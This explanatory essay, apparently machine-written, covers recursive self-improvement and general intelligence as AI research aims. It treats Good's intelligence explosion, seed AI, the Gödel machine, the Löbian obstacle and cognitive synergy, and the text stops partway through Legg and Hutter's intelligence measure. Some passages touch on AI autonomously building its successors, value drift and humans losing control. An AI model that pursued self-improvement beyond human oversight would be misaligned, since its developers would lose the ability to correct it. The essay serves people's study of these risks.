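# Recursive self-improvement and unified general intelligence as aims of AI research

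## What do the two aims mean, and who are the Singularitarians?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps make a more capable system, which is then better at making the next one. A unified general intelligence is one system whose abilities work together across many domains, rather than a collection of separate tools. Around 2000, a small movement whose members called themselves Singularitarians took up both as research aims, at a time when most AI researchers worked on much narrower problems. By 2026, leading AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were writing publicly about how close they had come to RSI.

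### Good's argument

The idea of an AI that builds better AI usually goes back, in the telling, to the statistician I. J. Good and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965. Good opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", and he guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The passage that later writers quote is only a few sentences long. Laid out in steps, it runs:

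1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out this condition. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

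Step 3 skips some reasoning, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. Suppose people design a machine, A, that is better than they are at designing machines. Then A can design a machine, B, that is more intelligent than any machine people can design. Since people can design A, B is more intelligent than A. The same reasoning then applies to B.

Chalmers then restated the argument with three labels. "AI" is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, which are far more cautious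 timescales than most enthusiasts give. Each premise holds only in the absence of what he called defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision by people or the machines not to go on.

There are two good objections to the argument. First, as Chalmers noted, it assumes that intelligence is a real property and that one system can have more of it than another. Second, the improvements may be too small. They could continue forever without adding up to much, just as gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never total more than 1. Even if each machine is better than the last, machines will leave people far behind only if something like what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis is true, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good gives no reason to believe this in his few sentences. Whether it holds depends on how hard AI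 research gets as it advances.

People often confuse Good's argument with a different one about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work. Once human-level machines do that work, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, at which point speed would be infinite. Physics rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers noted, but may still allow machines far faster than brains. The two arguments are logically independent, because machines could get faster without getting cleverer, and vice versa.

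### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham collected definitions from Good onwards. Good did not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" himself. Cunningham's earliest example of it is a 2007 book chapter by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about a "seed AI", a first program able to understand and improve its own design. People have since used the phrase to mean at least three different things.

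One meaning of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-rewriting, in which a program changes its own code and the changed program makes the next change. Another is successor design, in which an AI system designs and trains a separate, better system without changing itself. The loosest use is for laboratory feedback, in which AI tools speed up people's work and that work produces better tools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished the last two in June 2026. In the passages that Cunningham quotes, Clark called an AI that can autonomously design its own successor the "maximalist" version of RSI, and a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories the "prosaic" one.

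Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, wants to keep the phrase for self-rewriting, which is what he takes Yudkowsky to have meant in 2008. His reason is practical. A program that understood its own workings might notice that its working memory was too small for research and simply enlarge it. Today's AI systems have no such insight into themselves, so an AI that does AI research would curate data, tune parameters and build training environments much as human researchers do, with slower feedback. Lermen also thinks that a program with a clear view of its own preferences might manage to preserve them through a rewrite. An AI that trains a successor has no such advantage. It faces the problem of alignment, of making a system's aims match what its makers intend, just as people do, and the aims could drift a little with each generation. (He expects humans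 to lose control eventually in both cases.)

The distinction is useful, but the history is more complicated than "original meaning" suggests. On a later page about his work, Yudkowsky credits Good with the idea of an AI that rewrites itself, though in the passage Good wrote only that the machine could design better machines, which is successor design.

The companies do not agree on a definition either. In September 2026, Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI on improving models as RSI, while others mean AI that improves models fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because programmers use one generation of models to write code for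 the systems that create the next. By the strict definition, RSI has not happened yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines RSI as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds "We are not there yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. The two statements may not conflict, since the companies may be using different definitions.

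The press has also used the term inconsistently. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) used it in yet another sense, for models that keep learning after their makers have finished training them. By May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was applying it to AI that speeds up AI research. A month later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) relayed Clark's picture of each version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, building the next without human involvement.

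From here on, "RSI" alone has the broad sense given at the start, which includes laboratory feedback as long as the AI actually helps make a better AI. "Autonomous RSI" is the strong form, in which AI designs, trains and tests its successors with little or no human direction. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in machine intelligence caused by RSI, but a laboratory could have RSI for years without one.

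### General intelligence, and why it is a separate aim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ over which tasks count and which humans set the standard. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the futurist David Wood contrasts AGI with programs that plan routes, screen molecules for new medicines or win at games. Such programs can fail in situations outside their training, where a person would fall back on common sense. Wood says an AGI would have as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. A thousand specialised programs, with each task sent to the right one, might together cover the human range of abilities, but they would not be a unified general intelligence because nothing learned in one would help another.

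Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Chalmers's mouse comparison defines it by how far the AI exceeds humans, while the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, emphasizes breadth, requiring AI to be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". An AI that only thought faster than humans might not meet either definition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and supposed that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight.

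RSI and general intelligence are often treated as one ambition, partly because of Good's argument. He defined his machine as superior at every intellectual activity, but his argument used only one of them, the design of machines. A system that was superb at AI research and bad at everything else would work just as well for steps 3 and 4. Later writers have made this explicit. In a 2021 definition that Cunningham quotes, Holden Karnofsky described AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, and said it could be "either a single system or a collection of systems". *AI 2027* likewise defines one of its milestones, the superhuman AI researcher, by a single job.

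General intelligence without RSI is just as coherent. Most competent adults could not improve a leading AI model, and a machine with the same abilities might not be able to either, or its owners might not let it try.

Two guesses about how AI will develop connect the two aims. Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 chapter that true RSI would appear only after a seed AI had reached significant general intelligence, because a narrow program would not understand enough to redesign itself. The other guess reverses the order. If nobody knows how to build a general intelligence, a machine that is good at AI research might find out. Both guesses could be wrong, and evidence of progress towards one aim is not necessarily evidence of progress towards the other.

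### The Singularitarians

Academics largely ignored Good's paper when it appeared. The idea found an audience outside academia as the "singularity", a term Vinge introduced in a 1983 opinion article and developed ten years later in his essay for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. After that, he expected the new minds to set the pace of progress, and human beings to have reached a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

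Vinge saw AI as only one route to that point. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building a mind from scratch. He wasn't recruiting people to bring about the Singularity, which he thought competition made unavoidable if it was possible at all, and he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

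The enthusiasm came from the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present limits. Max More (2001), who coined the name, defined an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely long and become more intelligent. The Observer (1995) reported that they had their own T-shirts, handshake and vocabulary, as well as adopted names (More had been Max O'Connor). One of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will bring about a singularity. More's lexicon of Extropian terms still didn't include the word at the end of 2001, when he mentioned it as an obvious one to add.

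Yudkowsky wanted to use the word "Singularitarian" for a movement and, by his own account on the Alignment Forum's page about the term, asked Plus for ownership of it and got it. Yudkowsky (2000) then changed its meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles*, where he wrote that "the key word" was "act". Belief was no longer enough, and a Singularitarian now had to think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and work for it.

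Yudkowsky made four principles part of the definition: the Singularity itself, activism, "ultratechnology" and "globalism". Ultratechnology meant that the Singularity is a natural event, with nothing mystical about it, which people bring about through technology. Globalism meant that it must happen to humanity as a whole, so somebody who hoped to become a superintelligence alone and leave everyone else behind did not qualify. Other principles described views that members tended to hold but did not have to share. These included the hope of endless growth for every human being and opposition to banning dangerous technologies, since he expected bans to leave the work to rogue states and terrorists.

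The *Principles* are much less cautious than the movement's later reputation. Yudkowsky argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that humanity's best chance was to get the superintelligence as fast as possible. He even suggested that a superintelligence certain to exterminate everyone might still be a goal worth sharing. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence, but within months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not bring benevolence. The 2001 revision of the *Principles* already discusses "Friendly AI", and he later declared everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

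The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to its widest audience in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He defines a Singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. He also uses "Singularity" differently, to mean a period around 2045 when ever-faster technological change transforms human life. He bases this idea more on long trends in computing than on Good's loop.

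The core beliefs across these versions are that superintelligence is possible, that it is fairly near, that it is desirable if people guide it well, and (for Yudkowsky's activists) that people should work to bring it about. Wood, who has "singularitarian" printed on his business card, adds that superintelligence will be very hard to control and could go profoundly well or badly. Many people accept the first two core beliefs, which are forecasts, but not the others, which are value judgments. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that the companies are getting closer to fully autonomous AI research, which he called "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

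Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) observed that few people have ever wanted to be called Singularitarians. The name remains in use partly because of critics. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru made it the S in "TESCREAL", their acronym for a cluster of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines the S as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. This is close to Plus's 1991 meaning and doesn't include acting on the belief.

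## How was a self-improving program supposed to work?

Good argued that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one, but he didn't describe such a machine or how it would do this. Two researchers later proposed ways a program could improve itself. Yudkowsky's seed AI, from around 2000, would do so by understanding its own design. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial. Nobody has fully built either one.

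### Seed AI

Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that he had invented the term "seed AI". In another early message, he said a seed AI must understand its own source code (the instructions programmers write) and be able to rewrite that code and its overall architecture. It would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a seed AI, a self-improving program that would start below human level. He set a target date of 2010 but preferred 2005. The closest example he knew of was AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, whose rules of thumb could modify other rules of thumb.

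Plenty of programs alter their own code without understanding it. Some computer viruses do so to hide from antivirus software, and they are no better at anything afterwards. What Yudkowsky meant by understanding is clearest in a list of stages that Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a book chapter printed in 2007, set out for a program looking at its own code:

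1. The program can tidy or speed up code without changing the method that the code carries out, as the optimizing compilers that programmers use every day already do.
2. It has simple beliefs about what a piece of code is for, so it can see that two quite different pieces of code do the same job.
3. It can connect a measurement of its own thinking, such as how quickly a useful idea comes to mind, with the particular method responsible. It can then invent and test another method.
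4. It has a concept of intelligence and can trace the connection from there, through its own thinking, down to the code. It can add a new process that contributes to its intelligence in a new way.

Yudkowsky was careful to add that even a program at the fourth stage might invent things that were worse than what it already had.

He expected such a program to become good at this work. People evolved to see and hear, but not to program, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who paints one dot at a time. He proposed giving the AI a sense for code, comparable to sight, so that it would perceive a program's structure directly. An AI with that sense might beat people at programming before it matched them at anything else. It would also never get bored, and it could run billions of simple steps per second in sequence, while a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second.

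### The layers of the design

Yudkowsky thought that earlier AI projects had failed because each bet on a single principle, such as logic or parallel processing. His own design has five layers, each built on the one below:

1. **Code** is what the programmers write. Its counterpart in people is the neurons.
2. **Sensory modalities** are systems such as vision, which detect edges, shading and motion. Programmers can build much of this in.
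3. **Concepts** are patterns that the mind draws from experience, stores and uses again. The AI has to learn most of these for itself.
4. **Thoughts** are temporary arrangements of concepts, such as a sentence, which build up or change a mental image.
5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

His example of the layers working together is a triangular light bulb. When he tried to picture one, he saw a glass pyramid, noticed that its sharp edges could cut someone, and found that he had smoothed them, all in under a second. He had combined two concepts in visual imagery. Many AI programs of the time could not do this because they stored "light bulb" only as a label linked to other labels, and a label has no shape or edges.

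He also imagined programmers who did not know how addition works and who tried to enter every sum by hand. To cover all pairs of 32-bit numbers, they would need about 18 billion billion entries. A processor does the same job with a few rules for combining individual bits. Yudkowsky suspected that AI's long struggle to give machines common sense had a similar cause, and that researchers were writing down by hand the results of a lower layer that they had left out. (He admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair.)

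In this design, self-improvement is deliberation directed at the system's own lower layers. People can do very little of this because, although they can think about their thoughts, they cannot inspect or rewire their own neurons. A seed AI would be able to inspect and change every layer. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to form its own concepts, because it might be unable to modify knowledge that programmers had written by hand.

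In a February 2002 email, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into the general intelligence that had to come first, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into making the AI friendly. In *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he hoped first to get the parts of his 2001 design, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, working separately, then to get them to produce one thought together, with every step arranged in advance.

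### Getting better at getting better

A program can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, whatever is doing the improving stays fixed while the material it works on grows. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so culture has grown faster and faster, but the brains doing the learning have stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the new material also improves whatever is doing the improving.

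In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates weak self-improvement with a program that makes other programs run faster and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The faster version finishes sooner but uses the same techniques. For strong self-improvement, it would have to find techniques that the earlier version could not have found. By the same standard, a system that buys more memory has not improved itself recursively, though one that engineers a faster kind of memory might have. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software capable of strong self-improvement.

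Whether a program can keep improving itself depends on whether each improvement lets it find the next. Yudkowsky compared this to climbing a ladder on which each rung must give a good enough view to find the next one. He did not claim to know at what point a program could start improving itself without help, or how fast it would improve. At first, human programmers would make almost all of the progress. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

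Yudkowsky argued that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, it should be able to keep improving its own code, since people had already done the same job. The nanotechnology researcher J. S. Hall pointed out a gap in this kind of reasoning. If people can build their equal, that equal can build another, but it does not follow that either can build something better without limit. Yudkowsky argued that it would be a strange coincidence if a limit fell exactly at the level of the first species clever enough to study the question. That is a reasonable argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it does not answer Hall's objection, because self-improvement could pass the human level and still stall.

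The design also lacks a general test for whether a change is an improvement. Yudkowsky expected programmers to give the young AI clear performance measures for small parts of itself. Measuring the whole system is much harder. As Yampolskiy noted, a change that makes general-purpose software better in one area may make it worse in another, so it can be hard to say whether the new version is better overall.

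### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's design consists largely of such a test. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself. The machine holds a set of axioms, or starting assumptions, that describe its own hardware and software. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, since it can print out its own text.

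The rest of the axioms cover whatever the designers know about the environment, which events count as rewards, what each action costs, the rules of probability and the goal. The machine starts with two programs that share its time. One is a solver, which acts in the world, and which can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher. They work as follows:

1. The solver acts and collects rewards, perhaps quite badly.
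2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher runs many small programs. Each can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software, which Schmidhuber calls the *switchprog*, and try to prove something about it.
3. Every line of a proof must be an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory, or something that follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. An invalid step can't get in.
4. The searcher looks for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem. Roughly, it is that switching to the candidate at a certain moment will bring more reward than carrying on.
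5. If it finds such a proof, and the moment has not already passed, the machine runs the *switchprog*. This can rewrite the solver, the proof searcher and even the axioms.

"Reward" here has an exact meaning. Schmidhuber's usual choice of goal is the utility function

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, including everything in its memory, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at step t is r(t), and T is the last step of the machine's lifetime. E_μ is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities under a distribution μ. This distribution may be unknown, but the machine's axioms narrow it down to a set of candidates. Utility is therefore the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's lifetime, which includes the steps spent searching for proofs.

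The target theorem compares two utilities:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that is 1 if the machine is to switch to the new program and 0 if it is to keep its current software. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set to", and t₁ is the moment of the decision. The left side is the expected reward if the machine switches at t₁. The right side is the expected reward if it doesn't, in which case the current software would keep acting and searching for other rewrites.

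Schmidhuber mentions a world in which the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left at t₁ and each press earns a reward of 1. The axioms establish that no program can press more than once every two steps. The present solver spends most of its time planning and presses once every ten steps. The searcher has written a replacement that takes ten steps to install and then presses once every two steps.

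If the machine switches, it earns (1,000 − 10)/2 = 495. If it never switches, it earns 1,000/10 = 100. The proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting for another candidate. Suppose the searcher needs at least 20 steps to produce one. The old solver earns 2 during those steps, and even a replacement that took no time to install could then earn at most 980/2 = 490, for a total of 492. A longer wait would lower the total. Since 495 is more than 492, the searcher can prove the target theorem and the machine accepts the rewrite.

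Suppose there is also a second lever that gives a reward of 5 per press, and a candidate program that presses it instead. Switching to that program would be an excellent change, but if the axioms don't describe the second lever, the searcher cannot prove that the change is worthwhile, so the machine doesn't make it.

A little knowledge would be enough to change the outcome. If an axiom gave the second lever an even chance of always paying 5 or always paying nothing, a program could try that lever once and then keep to the better one. Its expected total would be (5 × 495 + 494)/2, or about 1,485, far more than the first lever alone would pay. Schmidhuber makes the general point that a Gödel machine can decide to run an experiment if the experiment's expected value is high enough.

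### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that any rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal" if its axioms are consistent, meaning that running the *switchprog* now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the right side of the target theorem already includes every rewrite the machine might find if it kept searching.

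The machine therefore rejects an improvement if waiting for a better one would earn more. Suppose a candidate presses the first lever every five steps and deletes the proof searcher to save time. It would earn 990/5 = 198, almost double what the old solver would earn by itself. But if the better program from the earlier example will be found 20 steps later, waiting will earn 2 + (980 − 10)/2 = 487. The target theorem for the five-step program is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it.

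The same reasoning covers later rewrites and changes to the goal. If a new program will later change itself again, those changes affect its expected reward, so the original comparison includes them. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if doing so scores better under the old one, so it can't switch to a goal that gives huge rewards for nothing.

A rewrite is "globally optimal" only compared with what this particular machine would otherwise do, and there may be far better programs that its searcher would never find. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, or that it will do so soon.

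An optimal rewrite does not have to make a Gödel machine more intelligent. If all the reward comes from one simple action, the best rewrite may delete most of the machine's software, including the proof searcher, and leave code that repeats that action forever. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting, but they show that recursive self-improvement happens in a Gödel machine only when the goal and the environment reward it.

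The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true, and consistent axioms can still be false. The designers might include an axiom that a lever gives a reward of 1 when it actually gives none. This axiom would contradict none of the others, so the machine could adopt a useless program on the basis of a valid proof.

### Changes that it cannot prove

The most practical objection is that proofs may take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If some program w would find the proof in f steps, the searcher will find one in at most a constant multiple of f steps. The constant is 1/P(w), where P(w) is w's share of the time. Computer scientists often ignore such constants, but this one can be very large. If there are 50 possible instructions and w is 20 instructions long, 1/P(w) is 50²⁰,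 or about 10³⁴. At a billion steps a second, that many steps would take much longer than the age of the universe. Yampolskiy classifies the method as brute force and says it is not feasible in practice.

Schmidhuber replies that the machine can also improve its proof searcher. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the short time the change takes, without calculating exact utilities. Later searches would then be faster. Designers could also add useful theorems to the axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch. But the machine must find its first useful proof before it can benefit from any speedup, and Schmidhuber left open which theorems to add. Better theorem provers would help with the search, but they would not supply true axioms about a messy environment.

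Some useful changes cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited time, a Gödel machine could not adopt a good rewrite if the statement that it was good were one of these. A related result, Rice's theorem, is that no general procedure can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the function it computes has a given nontrivial property. On the most pessimistic reading of these results, only trivial improvements are provable.

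Schmidhuber thinks this is too gloomy because Rice's theorem is about infinite classes of cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime and needs a proof only for the change at hand. This seems right, within limits, since it is often possible to prove things about particular programs even though no method works for all of them.

His other reply, that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either", is less convincing, because engineers regularly adopt changes that did well in trials without proving that they are improvements. Schmidhuber had earlier built learning programs that worked this way. They modified themselves freely, then from time to time undid any modification that had not led to faster reward over the long run. He considers this method much weaker in theory, since a change that has worked so far need not be the best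 one. However, it did solve a complex task on a real computer.

### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when a machine has to trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Imagine a machine, A, that takes an action only after proving from its axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor, B, that is faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot predict everything B will do, since if it could there would be little point in building B. It does know that B will act only on a proof. So A would like to reason as follows:

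1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever B does will be safe.

Step 2 is the problem. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the statement "if T proves X, then X", then T already proves X. A can therefore establish step 2 for a given action only if it can prove that the action is safe without relying on B, so it would have to check all of B's possible actions in advance. Adding step 2 to the axioms for every X doesn't help. If X is "0 = 1", the enlarged axioms would include the statement that they never prove 0 = 1, and by the theorem they would then prove it.

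One way out is to give B weaker axioms, which A can prove trustworthy using its own stronger ones. B must then give its own successor still weaker axioms, and so on. With a fixed number of levels, the series of successors eventually ends, even though the process was supposed to make each generation more capable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this, but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They left open how a machine should approve successors when it can only estimate probabilities.

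How much this matters to a Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. The machine may be able to prove that a faster lever-pressing routine is better without relying on any later proofs. But the most interesting rewrites improve the searcher, and much of their value comes from the rewrites the new searcher will make later. If the machine can't predict those, it has to assume they will be good because the new searcher will have proved them good, and it then runs into Löb's theorem. Schmidhuber had suggested that probabilistic machines would avoid some problems of consistency, since a prediction with a probability below 1 can fail without causing a contradiction. That might help, but it doesn't yet provide a rule for when to trust a successor.

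A person can trust a colleague's proofs without proving that mathematics is sound, and a machine could be built to do the same. It would, however, give up the certainty that made the Gödel machine attractive. The obstacle is therefore a serious problem for a machine that requires proof of every change, but less of a problem for recursive self-improvement in general.

### What both designs assume, and how trained systems differ

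Both designs need code that the machine can understand. A seed AI has to identify what each part of itself is for, and a Gödel machine has to derive the consequences of changing a part. People naturally assumed this would be possible when they expected to write an AI by hand. Today's large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, have comparatively simple programs. Most of their abilities come from billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and nobody writes by hand. Reading the weights does not reveal what they are for in the way that reading a well-written program does.

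Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that complete self-improvement requires a system to recover an adequate description of its own workings and run that description as a simulation. They constructed programs that do this in theory and proved them equivalent, in a certain sense, to Gödel machines. They also proved that no procedure can decide in general whether a modification is an improvement. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning they can monitor some of their own behaviour but lack full access to what produces it. They acknowledge that this is an assessment of how the models are built and does not follow from the mathematics alone.

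Both designs also need a goal to measure changes against. The Gödel machine's goal is a complete utility function, and the young seed AI's is a set of performance measures from its programmers. Trained systems usually have only partial measures, such as how well a model predicts text or how it scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). A higher score is evidence that a change has helped with those tasks, but it doesn't prove that the system will do better for the rest of its life.

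The biggest difference between these designs and trained systems may be where the gains come from. Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber both expected a machine to find large improvements mainly by thinking about its own design. Yudkowsky's AI could also test new methods, and Schmidhuber's could investigate its environment, but neither design depends on trials that take a lot of computing power and time to discover whether a rewrite works. Developers of trained systems do depend on such trials, because they often can't tell what a new training method or mixture of data will do until they have trained a model with it.

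Most newer self-improving systems therefore keep Schmidhuber's loop but replace the proof with a test. Zhang and colleagues sort them by what they change: the instructions given to a model, its stored memories and skills, its weights, or the ordinary code around it that controls when it calls a tool or tries again. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites this surrounding code and records each version's scores on programming tasks. The code is legible in the way both early designs required, but the language model that rewrites it is not.

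## Why aim at one general intelligence rather than many specialised systems?

A machine could improve itself without knowing anything about medicine, law or carpentry, so people who want one intelligence for all of these need reasons other than self-improvement. Their main reason is that human abilities seem to depend on one another. Their opponents reply that modern economies rely on specialisation, and that a large enough collection of limited systems could do anything a general intelligence could.

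### Problems that are hard to divide

Planning a journey requires memory of earlier journeys, and following someone's directions also requires language. Programmers could write a separate program for each ability, but the programs would have to share all the relevant information, and it is often hard to know in advance what will be relevant.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an everyday example in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to a long technical report. While he wrote, he had to keep an overall impression of the report in mind. The impression drew on conversations, essays and much of his background knowledge, and it kept changing as he went along. He didn't see how anyone could divide this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. (He accepts that a mind can have parts. His objection is to parts whose jobs people must define,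 or at least understand.)

Knowledge from one field also helps in others, as even K. Eric Drexler, a leading opponent of unified general intelligence, accepts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the report Ngo was answering, he suggests that translation software could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering.

New problems also do not come labelled by field. If a factory's output falls, the cause could be a worn bearing, an impure chemical or a quarrel on the night shift. A manager with a separate expert program for each would have to guess the cause to choose which program to use.

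In *Book Review*, his discussion of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander raises the problem of tasks with few precedents. A program can't learn to plan a defence against nuclear attack from past examples, because there are hardly any. People facing such a task use common sense, which Alexander thinks they have because they understand thousands of domains, "from gardening to ballistics".

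A single general system may also be cheaper to build. Ngo points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a thousand specialised services all need those faculties, a general system would let developers build them once.

### Cognitive synergy and OpenCog

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel based a design on abilities helping one another, which he calls "cognitive synergy". He and his colleagues used the idea in OpenCog, an open-source framework for building general AI.

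*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines synergy in terms of "stuckness". Two processes are synergistic if they can help each other when they get stuck. This requires more than being useful side by side. A calculator and a spell-checker are both useful, but neither can help the other with a hard case.

In OpenCog, the processes work on a shared store of knowledge called a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two items. "Anna gave Ben the key", for example, links three. Suppose a household robot built this way has to find a lost key. Its reasoning process could draw thousands of conclusions from the robot's knowledge of the house, but has no way to tell which to draw first. A pattern-finding process detects that lost keys have usually turned up in coats, so the reasoning process starts with coats. The next day the robot has to find a phone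 charger, and the pattern-finding process has no past cases to work from. The reasoning process supplies the fact that people carry chargers in their pockets, as they do keys, so the robot can use the pattern for keys to search for the charger.

Goertzel's paper builds up to this kind of system through a series of mathematical models, from simple agents that learn from rewards to PrimeAGI, a design that developers were then building on OpenCog. His later *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) treats the different processes as specialised versions of one procedure, which forms a model that fits the observations and then uses it to infer which actions will achieve the goal. One version might handle facts, another skills and another the senses. The system still uses several methods, but they are unified by sharing knowledge and helping one another.

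OpenCog did not become a general intelligence, and its developers later began rebuilding it as Hyperon. Large language models now have the widest range of abilities of any AI systems, and their developers train one big network rather than designing separate parts for logic or pattern-finding. Their success is evidence that researchers don't have to identify the processes behind intelligence and arrange their cooperation by hand. Cognitive synergy could still be a real feature of intelligence, and a trained network might develop something like it internally.

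### A measure of generality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines general intelligence without describing how a mind works inside. Its informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An environment can be any game, problem or world that the agent acts in and observes. As with a Gödel machine, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

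The formal measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
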